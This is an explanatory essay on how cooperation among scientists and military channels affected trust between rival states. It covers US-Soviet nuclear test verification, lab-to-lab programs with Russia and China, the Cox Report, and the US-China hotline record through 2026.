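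Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of the waves it sends through the earth. The American formula came mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits them better, so an explosion there looks larger than the same explosion in Nevada. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. In 1977, an official review panel agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting, but it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so legal Soviet tests could still look like violations.

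Monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union could improve estimates of the size of Soviet nuclear tests. For a 150-kiloton test, the method then in use gave a figure between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 percent of the time. Nearby stations could also record other kinds of seismic waves, each of which gives a separate estimate. Combining three independent estimates, each as uncertain as the first, would narrow the range to roughly 100 to 225 kilotons.

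The chance to set up such stations came after Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), by three physicists who worked on these projects, describes what followed. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the NRDC proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around each country's main test site. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a close adviser to Gorbachev, sought his government's approval over a weekend, and the two organizations signed an agreement on May 28. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9.

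The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) says the project was meant to demonstrate that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban. The project also required the Soviet government to keep a promise, because only the government could let foreigners install instruments around a nuclear test site. A state that planned to test secretly would have had good reason to refuse. But a greedy state that thought the Americans gained more from testing might also have wanted a ban, so Soviet consent was only moderate evidence of good intentions.

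The project impressed Congress more than the White House. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same, a vote von Hippel and colleagues credit to Soviet openness. In 1987, members of Congress proposed that the U.S. Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union, which the Soviets seemed willing to accept. The White House turned the proposal down while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

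Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the administration opposed a test ban mainly because it wanted to keep developing new weapons, which required tests, and not because of verification. If so, no evidence about Soviet conduct would have produced a ban, because the United States would not have wanted one even with a rival it trusted completely. The moratorium became law only in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

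Soviet openness also confirmed a real violation. In 1987, Velikhov took an American delegation, including three members of the House, to see a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward. The visitors concluded that the radar was for early warning and that its design made it unsuitable for directing a missile defense. That was reassuring, but its location still violated the treaty. Two years later, the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and his government began to tear the radar down. American officials had been right to accuse the Soviets of cheating on the radar, though they were probably wrong about the tests. Destroying an expensive radar was also a much clearer sign of changed intentions than letting Americans visit it.

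### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan officials wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests with their own technique, CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. At their December 1987 summit, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to try out the two countries' methods together (Reagan Library, 1988). Each side would explode a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists took measurements. The Nevada test took place on August 17, 1988, and the Kazakhstan test followed in September.

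The Nevada results were slightly embarrassing for the United States, which for once looked like the violator. The American cables gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviets' distant seismometers gave 140. American officials said that the explosion was within the limit, and van der Vink and Paine note that the cable readings were consistent with this, given the cable technique's 30 percent margin of error.

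In February 1990, the administration of George H. W. Bush stopped accusing the Soviets of "likely" violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty that September. The practical effect was small, because both countries said they had been keeping to the limit since 1976. CORRTEX also could not catch secret tests, because someone has to dig the hole for the cable beforehand. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a complete test ban saw these limitations as virtues. The longer the two sides spent on CORRTEX, the longer those officials could put off a ban. So a government can use technical cooperation to avoid a larger agreement.

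The scientists remember the experiment mainly for the people they met. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, said that working step by step had built trust (both quoted in *Lab-to-Lab*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). Siegfried Hecker, then the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled having steak and beer with a Soviet scientist on the evening after the Nevada test. The scientist told him that in future they should do joint science instead of joint verification (interview in Phippen 2020, *Doomed to Cooperate*).

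### The weapons laboratories after 1991

Hecker later edited a two-volume book on what followed, also called *Doomed to Cooperate*, with contributions from both sides. According to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, a review of the book, Mikhailov invited American weapons scientists in 1990 to the closed cities where the Soviet Union designed its bombs, and the Soviets had proposals for cooperation ready when the Americans arrived. Hecker wanted to accept the proposals, but Hecker (2017) recalls that he made little headway in Washington until the second half of 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart and President Bush began to worry that its weapons scientists would take their knowledge to other countries. The energy secretary, James Watkins, approved an exchange of visits that December.

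In February 1992, the Russian laboratory directors came to Los Alamos and to Lawrence Livermore in California. Hecker and Livermore's director, John Nuckolls, then went to Sarov and Snezhinsk, home to the two main Russian weapons laboratories. They met Yuli Khariton, who had overseen the building of the first Soviet atomic bomb. "I've been waiting forty years for this," he said, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996).

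The visitors had expected to be far ahead in computer simulation, but the Russians showed them superb three-dimensional calculations of implosions, done on much weaker computers. When Hecker asked how, they said that Americans had grown lazy with their powerful machines, while the Russians had been forced to think. He left convinced that the Russians were as good as his own people. This was valuable to know, but it had little to do with trust, since an opponent's competence eases fears of an accident but heightens fears of war.

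Neither government wanted to move as fast as the scientists, who had drawn up a list of joint projects, mostly in fundamental research, with some work on safeguarding nuclear material. Washington rejected much of the list because its main concern was that Russian experts might sell their skills. Moscow feared what the Americans might learn. The laboratories began with science they could safely share. In 1994, Charles Curtis, a senior official at the Energy Department, gave Hecker permission to work more closely with the Russians on protecting their nuclear materials.

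In *Epilogue*, the book's closing chapter, Hecker (2023) credits this order for the program's success. He thinks joint science let people on both sides overcome their suspicions and made them willing to cooperate on security. His account fits the gradualist argument well, since small, harmless steps came before sensitive ones. But Washington's growing fear of loose nuclear material could also explain why it approved the security work in 1994, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

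The danger was large. Hecker puts the Russian stock of plutonium at close to 150,000 kilograms. At about six kilograms per bomb, that is enough for 25,000 bombs. Several thousand scientists and engineers eventually took part in the cooperation, according to *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford center where Hecker worked.

A separate series of unofficial workshops, which the NRDC helped organize, led to the largest deal. At the Washington workshop in October 1991, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Mikhailov that uranium from surplus Soviet warheads could become fuel for power plants. Mikhailov, then a deputy minister, soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, into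 fuel that met about half the needs of American reactors. Von Hippel and colleagues put the proceeds at roughly $17 billion. Both sides benefited throughout the deal, so it needed much less trust than a promise that one side could break after collecting the benefits.

Hecker writes that none of the West's fears came true. There was no serious nuclear accident, very little material went missing, few experts took their skills abroad, and nobody stole a weapon. We can't tell how much of this was due to the laboratories. Hecker gives much of the credit to the patriotism of Russian scientists, who stayed at their posts through terrible economic conditions. The income from uranium may have helped too.

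The cooperation had already been declining for about a decade when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. After that, both governments refused to let their weapons scientists meet or attend each other's conferences, although neither had accused the scientists of breaking their promises. Washington withheld cooperation on science and nuclear energy as part of its response but was still willing to work on security. Moscow wanted the scientific cooperation but no longer wanted American help with its nuclear complex. According to Hecker, each government treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favor it could withhold.

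The friendships survived, but they couldn't do much on their own. Hecker's Russian colleagues had planned to edit the book with him, but in 2014 they told him they no longer could. They still let him use their articles, which had already passed security review.

### Did contact or political change come first?

Political change came before each of these exchanges, so none of them is a simple case of scientists befriending each other and their hostile governments then starting to cooperate. Kraft and colleagues consider the thaw after Stalin's death the most important condition that made Pugwash possible. The seismic stations needed the consent of a Soviet government that had already stopped testing and wanted the Americans to stop too. Reagan and Gorbachev arranged the 1988 experiment themselves, and Hecker made no progress until his president was frightened.

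The evidence that trust spread from the scientists to their governments is also weak. Curtis, who was an official, wrote in the book's foreword that the scientists had helped build trust where there was none. The Bush administration softened its charge about the tests after the 1988 experiment. But by then Gorbachev had signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and announced large troop cuts, either of which should have mattered more than the experiment. Avrorin remembered an American at the Soviet test site telling him that he could no longer imagine how their countries could start a war, now that he saw the Soviets were people just like him. But American officials had never doubted the decency of ordinary Soviets.

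Contact between scientists seems to have mattered most as preparation for later cooperation. In early 1983, when relations were very bad, Velikhov was already discussing a ban on antisatellite weapons with the American physicist Richard Garwin, according to Physics Today. That spring he set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists to discuss arms control. When Gorbachev later wanted to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban, Velikhov was his adviser and knew which Americans to ask. Gorbachev could have made the offer through diplomats, but that would probably have taken longer, and Americans might have found it harder to believe without their own seismologists running the instruments.

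This kind of preparation influences policy only if a leader is willing to listen. Velikhov could take a proposal to his government on a weekend and return with its consent, while his American partners had to work through Congress, where their moratorium took six years. Von Hippel and colleagues think today's governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists. They also note that few people in 1985 predicted what Gorbachev would do, which is a reason to maintain such contacts even when nobody in power is interested.

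## What has scientific exchange between the United States and China left behind?

American and Soviet scientists met in small numbers and under close watch. Scientific exchange between the United States and China grew far larger, and most of it was in civilian fields. By 2019–20, more than 370,000 Chinese students were enrolled in the United States. Even so, the two governments did not come to trust each other, which suggests that contact between scientists is not enough to build such trust.

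### The 1979 agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in 1979, the year their countries opened diplomatic relations. It covered agriculture, energy, space, health, the environment, earth sciences, engineering and scholarly exchange, among other subjects, according to VOA. Government agencies added nearly 100 protocols of their own to this framework, according to Zhang (2024), in *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation, despite tech wars*. The agreement also encouraged universities and laboratories to work together. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* credits this official endorsement with helping cooperation grow at every level, from graduate students to established laboratories.

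In the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers jointly followed about 250,000 pregnancies in China to see whether folic acid pills prevented neural tube defects, severe malformations of the brain and spine. Berry, Li and colleagues reported in 1999 that in the northern region, where the defects were common, the rate was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 among those who took it around the time of conception. In the south, the rate was 1.0 without folic acid and 0.6 with it.

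The project was a great success, but it required very little trust because both governments wanted fewer sick babies and neither could have used the findings to harm the other. Exchanges between nuclear weapons scientists required more trust because they did carry that risk.

### Weapons scientists start to meet

In the 1980s, when both countries saw the Soviet Union as their main adversary, American and Chinese weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories. The Americans mostly wanted to learn about China's weapons program, which they knew little about.

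Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Behind the bamboo curtain* (2020) interviews two men who went to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in June 1990. Their party included the heads of intelligence at Los Alamos and at the U.S. Department of Energy. One of the interviewees, Terry Hawkins, paced out the length of a test tunnel because the distance to the detonation point indicates roughly how large the explosion is. The Chinese general escorting him noticed, smiled and offered to tell him the figure. According to AFSA's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*, what American visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of China's weapons more precisely.

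The hosts had their own reasons for being open. China had stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1980, so foreigners could no longer see what it was capable of. John Hopkins, the other man interviewed, thought the Chinese wanted the visitors to go home and report a competent adversary, which he called "a key part of deterrence". The hosts also bugged his hotel room. Both sides got what they wanted without having to trust each other, except that the Americans declined the joint research the Chinese would have liked.

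### The laboratory program of 1994–98

A more ambitious program began in July 1994, when Robert Einhorn of the State Department asked the Energy Department to set up scientific contacts with China on arms control. The US government wanted China to join a treaty banning all nuclear tests and worried that Chinese organizations were supplying Pakistan's nuclear program. China had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, and its weapons scientists had almost no experience checking compliance with arms agreements.

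Prindle (1998), who managed China programs at Sandia, describes the work in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Sandia was one of three American weapons laboratories that took part, along with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research center near Beijing, joined some projects. One of the program's three stated objectives was to find technical ways of "building mutual trust" by sharing information about nuclear facilities while protecting each country's secrets. The program is therefore one of the few cases in which the two governments set out to do what gradualists recommend.

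The exchange was tiny, with a peak effort equivalent to two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999). Each country paid its own way, unlike in the much larger American program with Russia's weapons laboratories.

In August 1997, American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons laboratories help their government control exports of nuclear technology. Eighteen scientists from the Chinese academy traveled 28 hours to attend. In the same week, the Chinese government issued new rules on nuclear exports. The workshop can't have caused them, since the organizers had planned it around official talks on the subject. But the academy's scientists learned there how they might advise on such rules. A representative of the academy said afterward that his colleagues knew the critical technologies and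 that "the government has to listen to us".

The main project, a demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material, opened near Beijing in July 1998. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans supplied sensors, alarms and accounting software. Scientists from the two countries wrote a primer on the subject in both languages.

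Both sides gained. The Chinese learned modern methods of protecting nuclear material and became more confident about joining arms control agreements. The Americans got a look at a closed community, and the U.S. embassy called the 1997 workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S.-China Mission Rushes Bomb-Grade Nuclear Fuel Out of Africa* (2017) quotes Nancy Hayden, a Sandia expert who learned why her Chinese colleagues recoiled from American talk of "transparency". It reminded them of the Cultural Revolution, when people had to write confessions and inform on their families.

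There is some evidence that small steps were leading to larger ones. In 1996, the Americans proposed a joint study of the seismic signals from mining, which would help monitors tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's tests, refused because it feared giving away data that would reveal the size of past explosions. In June 1998, it still lacked permission for any joint work. But late that year, after the Beijing demonstration, the program's joint steering committee picked seismic work with the institute as a next step.

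That is how gradual trust-building should look, but other events could also explain it. President Bill Clinton had visited Beijing that June, and China was reorganizing the military bureaucracy that had withheld permission. The program collapsed within months, so we will never know whether the seismic work would have gone ahead.

### The Cox Report

In June 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October, the committee widened its inquiry to include espionage at the weapons laboratories. Some of its conclusions came out in January 1999, and a declassified version of the full report followed on May 25.

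The House Select Committee charged that China had stolen information about the W-88, the compact warhead on American submarine missiles, and had twice stolen information about neutron bombs. It also said that China had design information on every thermonuclear warhead deployed on American ballistic missiles, and that the thefts put China's knowledge "on a par with our own".

*The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) reproduces the Cox committee's passage on the laboratory exchanges. The committee wrote that senior managers from the Chinese academy had visited the laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence", and that their presence made it easier for China to pick out American scientists as targets. It acknowledged that the Energy Department regarded some of what it had learned from the exchanges as unique, but complained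 that the government had never properly weighed the risks against the benefits.

Critics of the Cox Report included John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, who thought it had been rushed and contained statements that would not stand up to scrutiny. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* gives his example of a mistake on the first page, which said that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb when it had deployed three kinds. He also called the "on a par" claim "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999).

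Johnston and colleagues, writing for a Stanford research center, found no evidence in the report that anything had leaked through the exchanges. They describe heavy precautions. A group from several government agencies approved every topic in advance. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office. Americans visiting China traveled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterward.

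Marco Di Capua, who wrote the Stanford chapter on the exchanges, worked on Chinese affairs at Livermore and was defending a program close to his own job. But the dates support him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, the W-88 information reached China in the 1980s. The first neutron bomb theft came to light in the late 1970s. A program that began in 1994 can't have been the source of either. The looser visits of the 1980s may have been a source, but nobody has shown that they were.

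The espionage was probably real. In April 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying (Arms Control Association, *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*), but they couldn't determine how much it had obtained, or how. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the sources might include stolen documents, careless remarks by American scientists at conferences, the press, declassified reports and China's own research. A separate review for the president that year, led by former senator Warren Rudman, found a dismal record of resistance to security measures at the Energy Department. The committee had good reason to worry about the laboratories, but it didn't show that this program was to blame.

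The Chinese side stopped the exchanges first. In February 1999, the Northwest Institute said the seismic work would have to wait for a better time, and China's chief arms control diplomat canceled a visit to Sandia because his presence would inflame passions. Other cancellations followed. In December, American prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-American physicist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. After he had spent nine months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count and the government dropped the other 58.

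### What grew back

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the U.S. government became much more afraid of terrorists obtaining bomb-grade uranium. Some of that uranium was in small research reactors China had built in other countries. American and Chinese civilian scientists spent ten years working out how to convert one in Ghana to safer fuel, and in August 2017 they flew its old core, about a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium, back to China. They also worked together at a nuclear security center that China opened in Beijing in 2016. The U.S. Energy Department got an exception to American law to send the center a small sample of plutonium.

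Weapons scientists took no part in this. The head of the Chinese academy wanted an American apology before the laboratory program could resume, according to Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy analyst in Beijing. When the Obama administration planned to revive the exchanges in 2011, critics told The Washington Times that the program of the 1990s had produced one of the worst cases of nuclear espionage, a stronger charge than the Cox committee had made. By 2017, the United States had still not apologized, and key members of Congress opposed any such cooperation. Matthew Bunn of Harvard, who doubts that the exchanges had anything to do with the spying, thought both governments had been "excessively stiff-necked".

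### The narrowing since 2011

Congress restricted cooperation in space in 2011 through the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral projects with China. Exceptions are possible, but Freeman notes that the FBI must first certify that the Chinese participants pose no threat of stealing intellectual property or committing human rights abuses, and few politicians would want to defend that certification. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an analysis that finds the paperwork "heavily discourages" NASA's leaders from proposing projects at all.

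In November 2018, the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Its defendants came to include many academics accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges under the main law against economic espionage. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, conceding that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

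The initiative frightened many more people than it charged. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academics and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian-American scholars ran the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) did not rely on self-reports. They followed more than 113,000 scientists in the years around a parallel set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the U.S. government's main funder of medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

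The 1979 agreement came up for renewal in 2023, and the two governments extended it for short periods while they argued over a new version. They signed that version on December 13, 2024, and it runs for five years from August 2024. McKenzie (2024) reports in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* that it covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work on critical and emerging technologies. Lan (2024) names AI and semiconductors among the exclusions in *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*, an article in a Chinese state magazine. The agreement still covers climate, oceans, geology, influenza and air quality. It also has rules on sharing data equally and protecting researchers' safety.

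The agreement should run until August 2029, but it covers only cooperation between the two governments, and American agencies have been closing off much other scientific cooperation. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research, replaced case-by-case approval with a ban on working with Chinese institutions on government lists. The lists include hundreds of leading universities and laboratories. The NSF set the ban to start on October 1.

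A White House proposal from May 2026 would go further, stopping researchers from using any federal grant to collaborate with countries that Washington regards as adversaries unless a law or a political appointee allows it. Unlike the Wolf Amendment, it would cover projects with many member countries, so a single Chinese partner could force Americans out of a large physics experiment. Congress has blocked the rule, but only through December 11, 2026, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule.

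### How much exchange is left?

Scientific exchange between the United States and China has left a great deal behind. The Institute of International Education counted 265,919 Chinese students in the United States in 2024–25, down 29 percent from the peak of 372,532 five years earlier. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) describes the fall as steady.

Joint research on AI is no longer growing quickly, but it hasn't collapsed. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. At the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, *WIRED* counted 141 such papers out of 5,290, or just under 3 percent, about the same share as in 2024.

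### Why didn't all this prevent distrust?

One explanation is that most scientific exchange has nothing to do with security policy. The large programs studied birth defects, earthquakes and influenza, while the program that dealt with nuclear weapons employed about six Americans. Under the theory of costly signals, we shouldn't expect the large programs to have built much trust, because a greedy China would have wanted American training as much as a security-seeking one would. Both would have had the same reason to stay in the agreement for 45 years.

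The small program did deal with security matters, which weakens this explanation. It taught Chinese weapons scientists how their American counterparts advise on export controls, and it may have brought a secretive testing institute close to accepting joint seismic work. Zhao thinks more contact could help Chinese nuclear scientists argue against the hawks in their military. That could be true, but the scientists would still need leaders who listened to them.

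Another explanation is that exchange helped for as long as the two countries wanted the same things. The timing fits well, since weapons scientists first met when both governments feared the Soviet Union, and civilian nuclear cooperation revived when both feared terrorists. The broader relationship soured as China became a serious competitor in technology. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025) says that China probably benefited more from the agreement in the past, but that the United States now has more to gain because China leads in several fields. Washington has nonetheless restricted the agreement during this period, which suggests that officials now care more about what China might gain than about what Americans might learn.

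But the same timing could mean that exchange did little to improve relations. If scientists work together whenever their governments' interests align, their cooperation may be a result of good relations rather than a cause. The best evidence that exchange did more is the testing institute's apparent change of mind in 1998, which is a single case that was cut short.

The harshest explanation is that exchange worsened distrust by giving away technology, but the evidence that organized exchanges leaked weapons secrets is weak. Intelligence officials thought that conversations at conferences might have been one of several ways China learned American nuclear secrets, yet the program that suffered most from the accusation was among the most tightly controlled. Chinese students and researchers did take home much legitimate knowledge, as both governments intended, so critics can reasonably say that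 the United States helped train its main rival.

Spying is also weaker evidence of a rival's intentions than people tend to assume, because security-seeking states do it too. The Americans, for example, took two intelligence chiefs to Lop Nur. If 80 percent of security-seeking states and 95 percent of greedy ones would steal a warhead design when they had the chance, catching a rival doing so should lower trust, meaning the probability that it is security-seeking, only from 0.50 to 0.46. A theft matters more because it can make the rival stronger, which raises the stakes of the next agreement and the level of trust that agreement requires.

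The accusation did damage whether or not it was fair. Many Americans concluded that China had used the exchanges to spy, and many Chinese experts felt insulted by a charge they thought false. A scientist who talks with a foreign colleague can't prove afterward that nothing secret came up, so this kind of suspicion is very hard to dispel. The precautions of the 1990s may have kept the secrets safe, but most were invisible to the public and much of Congress, and they did nothing to save the program once the charges came out.

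## Why have U.S.–China military hotlines and talks built so little confidence?

American and Chinese ships and aircraft will keep meeting near China's coast however bad relations get, and a collision could start a crisis that neither government wants. Since 1998, the two militaries have set up several channels for handling such accidents, but in most of the crises that followed, Chinese leaders refused American calls or delayed answering them.

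### How a channel earns confidence

Almost any government would agree to install a hotline, so a government learns little about what its rival wants from the rival's agreement to one. The line's value in a crisis depends on how the two sides have used it on small matters. If officers regularly use it to announce exercises and complain about reckless pilots, each side finds out whether the other answers, tells the truth and acts on complaints.

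That record also determines what officials can learn from an unanswered call. Suppose an American ship is damaged near China, and officials in Washington see a 5 percent chance that this is the start of an attack. They call Beijing and nobody answers. If China ignores one call in ten after ordinary accidents but would ignore nine in ten before an attack, the silence should raise their estimate to about 32 percent. If China instead ignores eight in ten after ordinary accidents, the silence should raise it only to about 6 percent. An answer would also reassure them less, lowering the estimate to 2.6 percent instead of 0.6, so a government that often ignores calls makes the hotline less useful even when it does answer.

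### What the American and Soviet navies managed

U.S.–China military hotlines and talks are usually compared with the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow in May 1972. Before then, the two countries' warships and aircraft had often challenged each other and sometimes collided. The naval historian David Winkler lists some 250 adversarial encounters in a book covering 1945 to 2016, according to Bogart's review of it, *Incidents at Sea*. The agreement told crews to avoid collisions, keep spy ships at a safe distance and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns at each other. A navy that thought the other had broken the rules could protest through a naval attaché, and delegations met every year to review the complaints.

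The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that Vice Admiral John Weinel told his delegation to show no interest in secrets and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man.

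Incidents fell substantially in the first decade, according to Winkler, and became much less severe, according to a review from Air University. Détente may explain part of the fall, since relations between the two governments were already improving when they signed. The record after relations worsened is stronger evidence of the agreement's effect.

In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the U.S. Navy counted eight Soviet violations of the Incidents at Sea Agreement against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing the agreement's annual review, due in Moscow the next month. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) describes how a legal adviser talked the Pentagon out of it, arguing that a postponement could let the Soviets claim a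 breach of the agreement and that the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The Americans went but skipped the lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews changed behavior on both sides. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when Americans raised a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". He said the U.S. Navy had also changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. That September, the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner and then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement, and the harassment ended. An American admiral recalled that at the next review, the Soviets discussed their conduct openly and did everything they could to save the agreement.

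The agreement covered only the high seas, so it gave no clear guidance in early 1988, when Soviet ships rammed two American warships passing close to Crimea. Washington postponed the 1985 review from May to November after the killing of an American officer in East Germany. But the annual meetings otherwise continued through the worst years of the 1980s, when all other military contacts had stopped, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. They outlasted the Soviet Union, with some long gaps. At a review in Naples in June 2016, American officers complained about close Russian passes (Stars and Stripes, 2016), and the two navies met in Moscow as late as May 2021 (U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow*).

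It helped that both navies kept the proceedings private. The Americans even had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". In private, a Soviet admiral could admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise to punish him. The Soviet Navy also had its own reason to protect the agreement, because dealing directly with the U.S. Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

The agreement is better evidence that a channel can make conduct predictable than that it can build trust between governments. Each navy learned that the other would act on a complaint. But American officials' view of Soviet aims improved only in the late 1980s, after about 15 years of reviews, and Gorbachev's reforms and arms cuts explain that change much better than the reviews do.

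### The American and Chinese record

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It copied much of the 1972 agreement, including private annual meetings, though the Americans kept the words "incidents at sea" out of the title because of their Cold War associations. That April, the two governments announced a secure telephone line between their presidents. A telephone link between the two militaries followed in 2008, after years of negotiation.

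In November 2014, the two defense ministries agreed on rules of behavior for encounters at sea. A separate memorandum covered notice of major military activities. In September 2015, they added rules for encounters in the air and agreed to send each other crisis information over their defense telephone link. The stated purpose of sharing this information was to "reduce risk, foster mutual trust, and increase openness" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link*, 2015). A working group on crisis communications began in 2020.

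*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews what happened when Washington tried to reach Beijing in a crisis, through these channels or others.

| Crisis | What the Americans tried | What the Chinese side did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: the United States accidentally bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton called President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days and suspended military contacts |
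| 2001: a U.S. surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The U.S. ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry took the call after 12 hours |
| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The U.S. Navy asked for it back by radio | The crew acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
| 2020: China fears an American attack before the U.S. election | General Mark Milley, the top U.S. officer, contacted his counterpart | The counterpart took the call, and Milley reassured him |
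| August 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin asked to talk over the defense telephone link | The defense minister refused |

After Pelosi's visit, Beijing also canceled several sets of military talks, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement. Those meetings are the closest thing the two countries have to the Incidents at Sea reviews, which the Soviets and Americans kept up through their dispute over Afghanistan.

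President Xi promised President Biden in November 2023 that military contacts would resume, and they mostly did. The two defense ministers met in Singapore in 2024, and the maritime talks went ahead that November. But Freeman notes that China canceled nuclear arms control talks the same year because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

Military contact declined again in 2025, during the trade war. China's defense minister, Dong Jun, stayed away from that year's conference in Singapore. In *After the Parade*, Thompson (2025) warned in September that the lack of sustained military contact was making the security dilemma between the two countries more dangerous. Dong spoke with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth by video that month and met him in October. In July 2026, Alvaro Smith, a Pentagon official, told guests at the Chinese embassy that communication between the militaries was "stronger than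 it has been in years" (Robson (2026)).

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to speed up work on crisis communications. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) adds that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on this "as soon as possible". The crisis working group met for the fourth time on November 2–3. Later that month, the two sides held the maritime talks in Shanghai and reviewed how well they had followed the rules for encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

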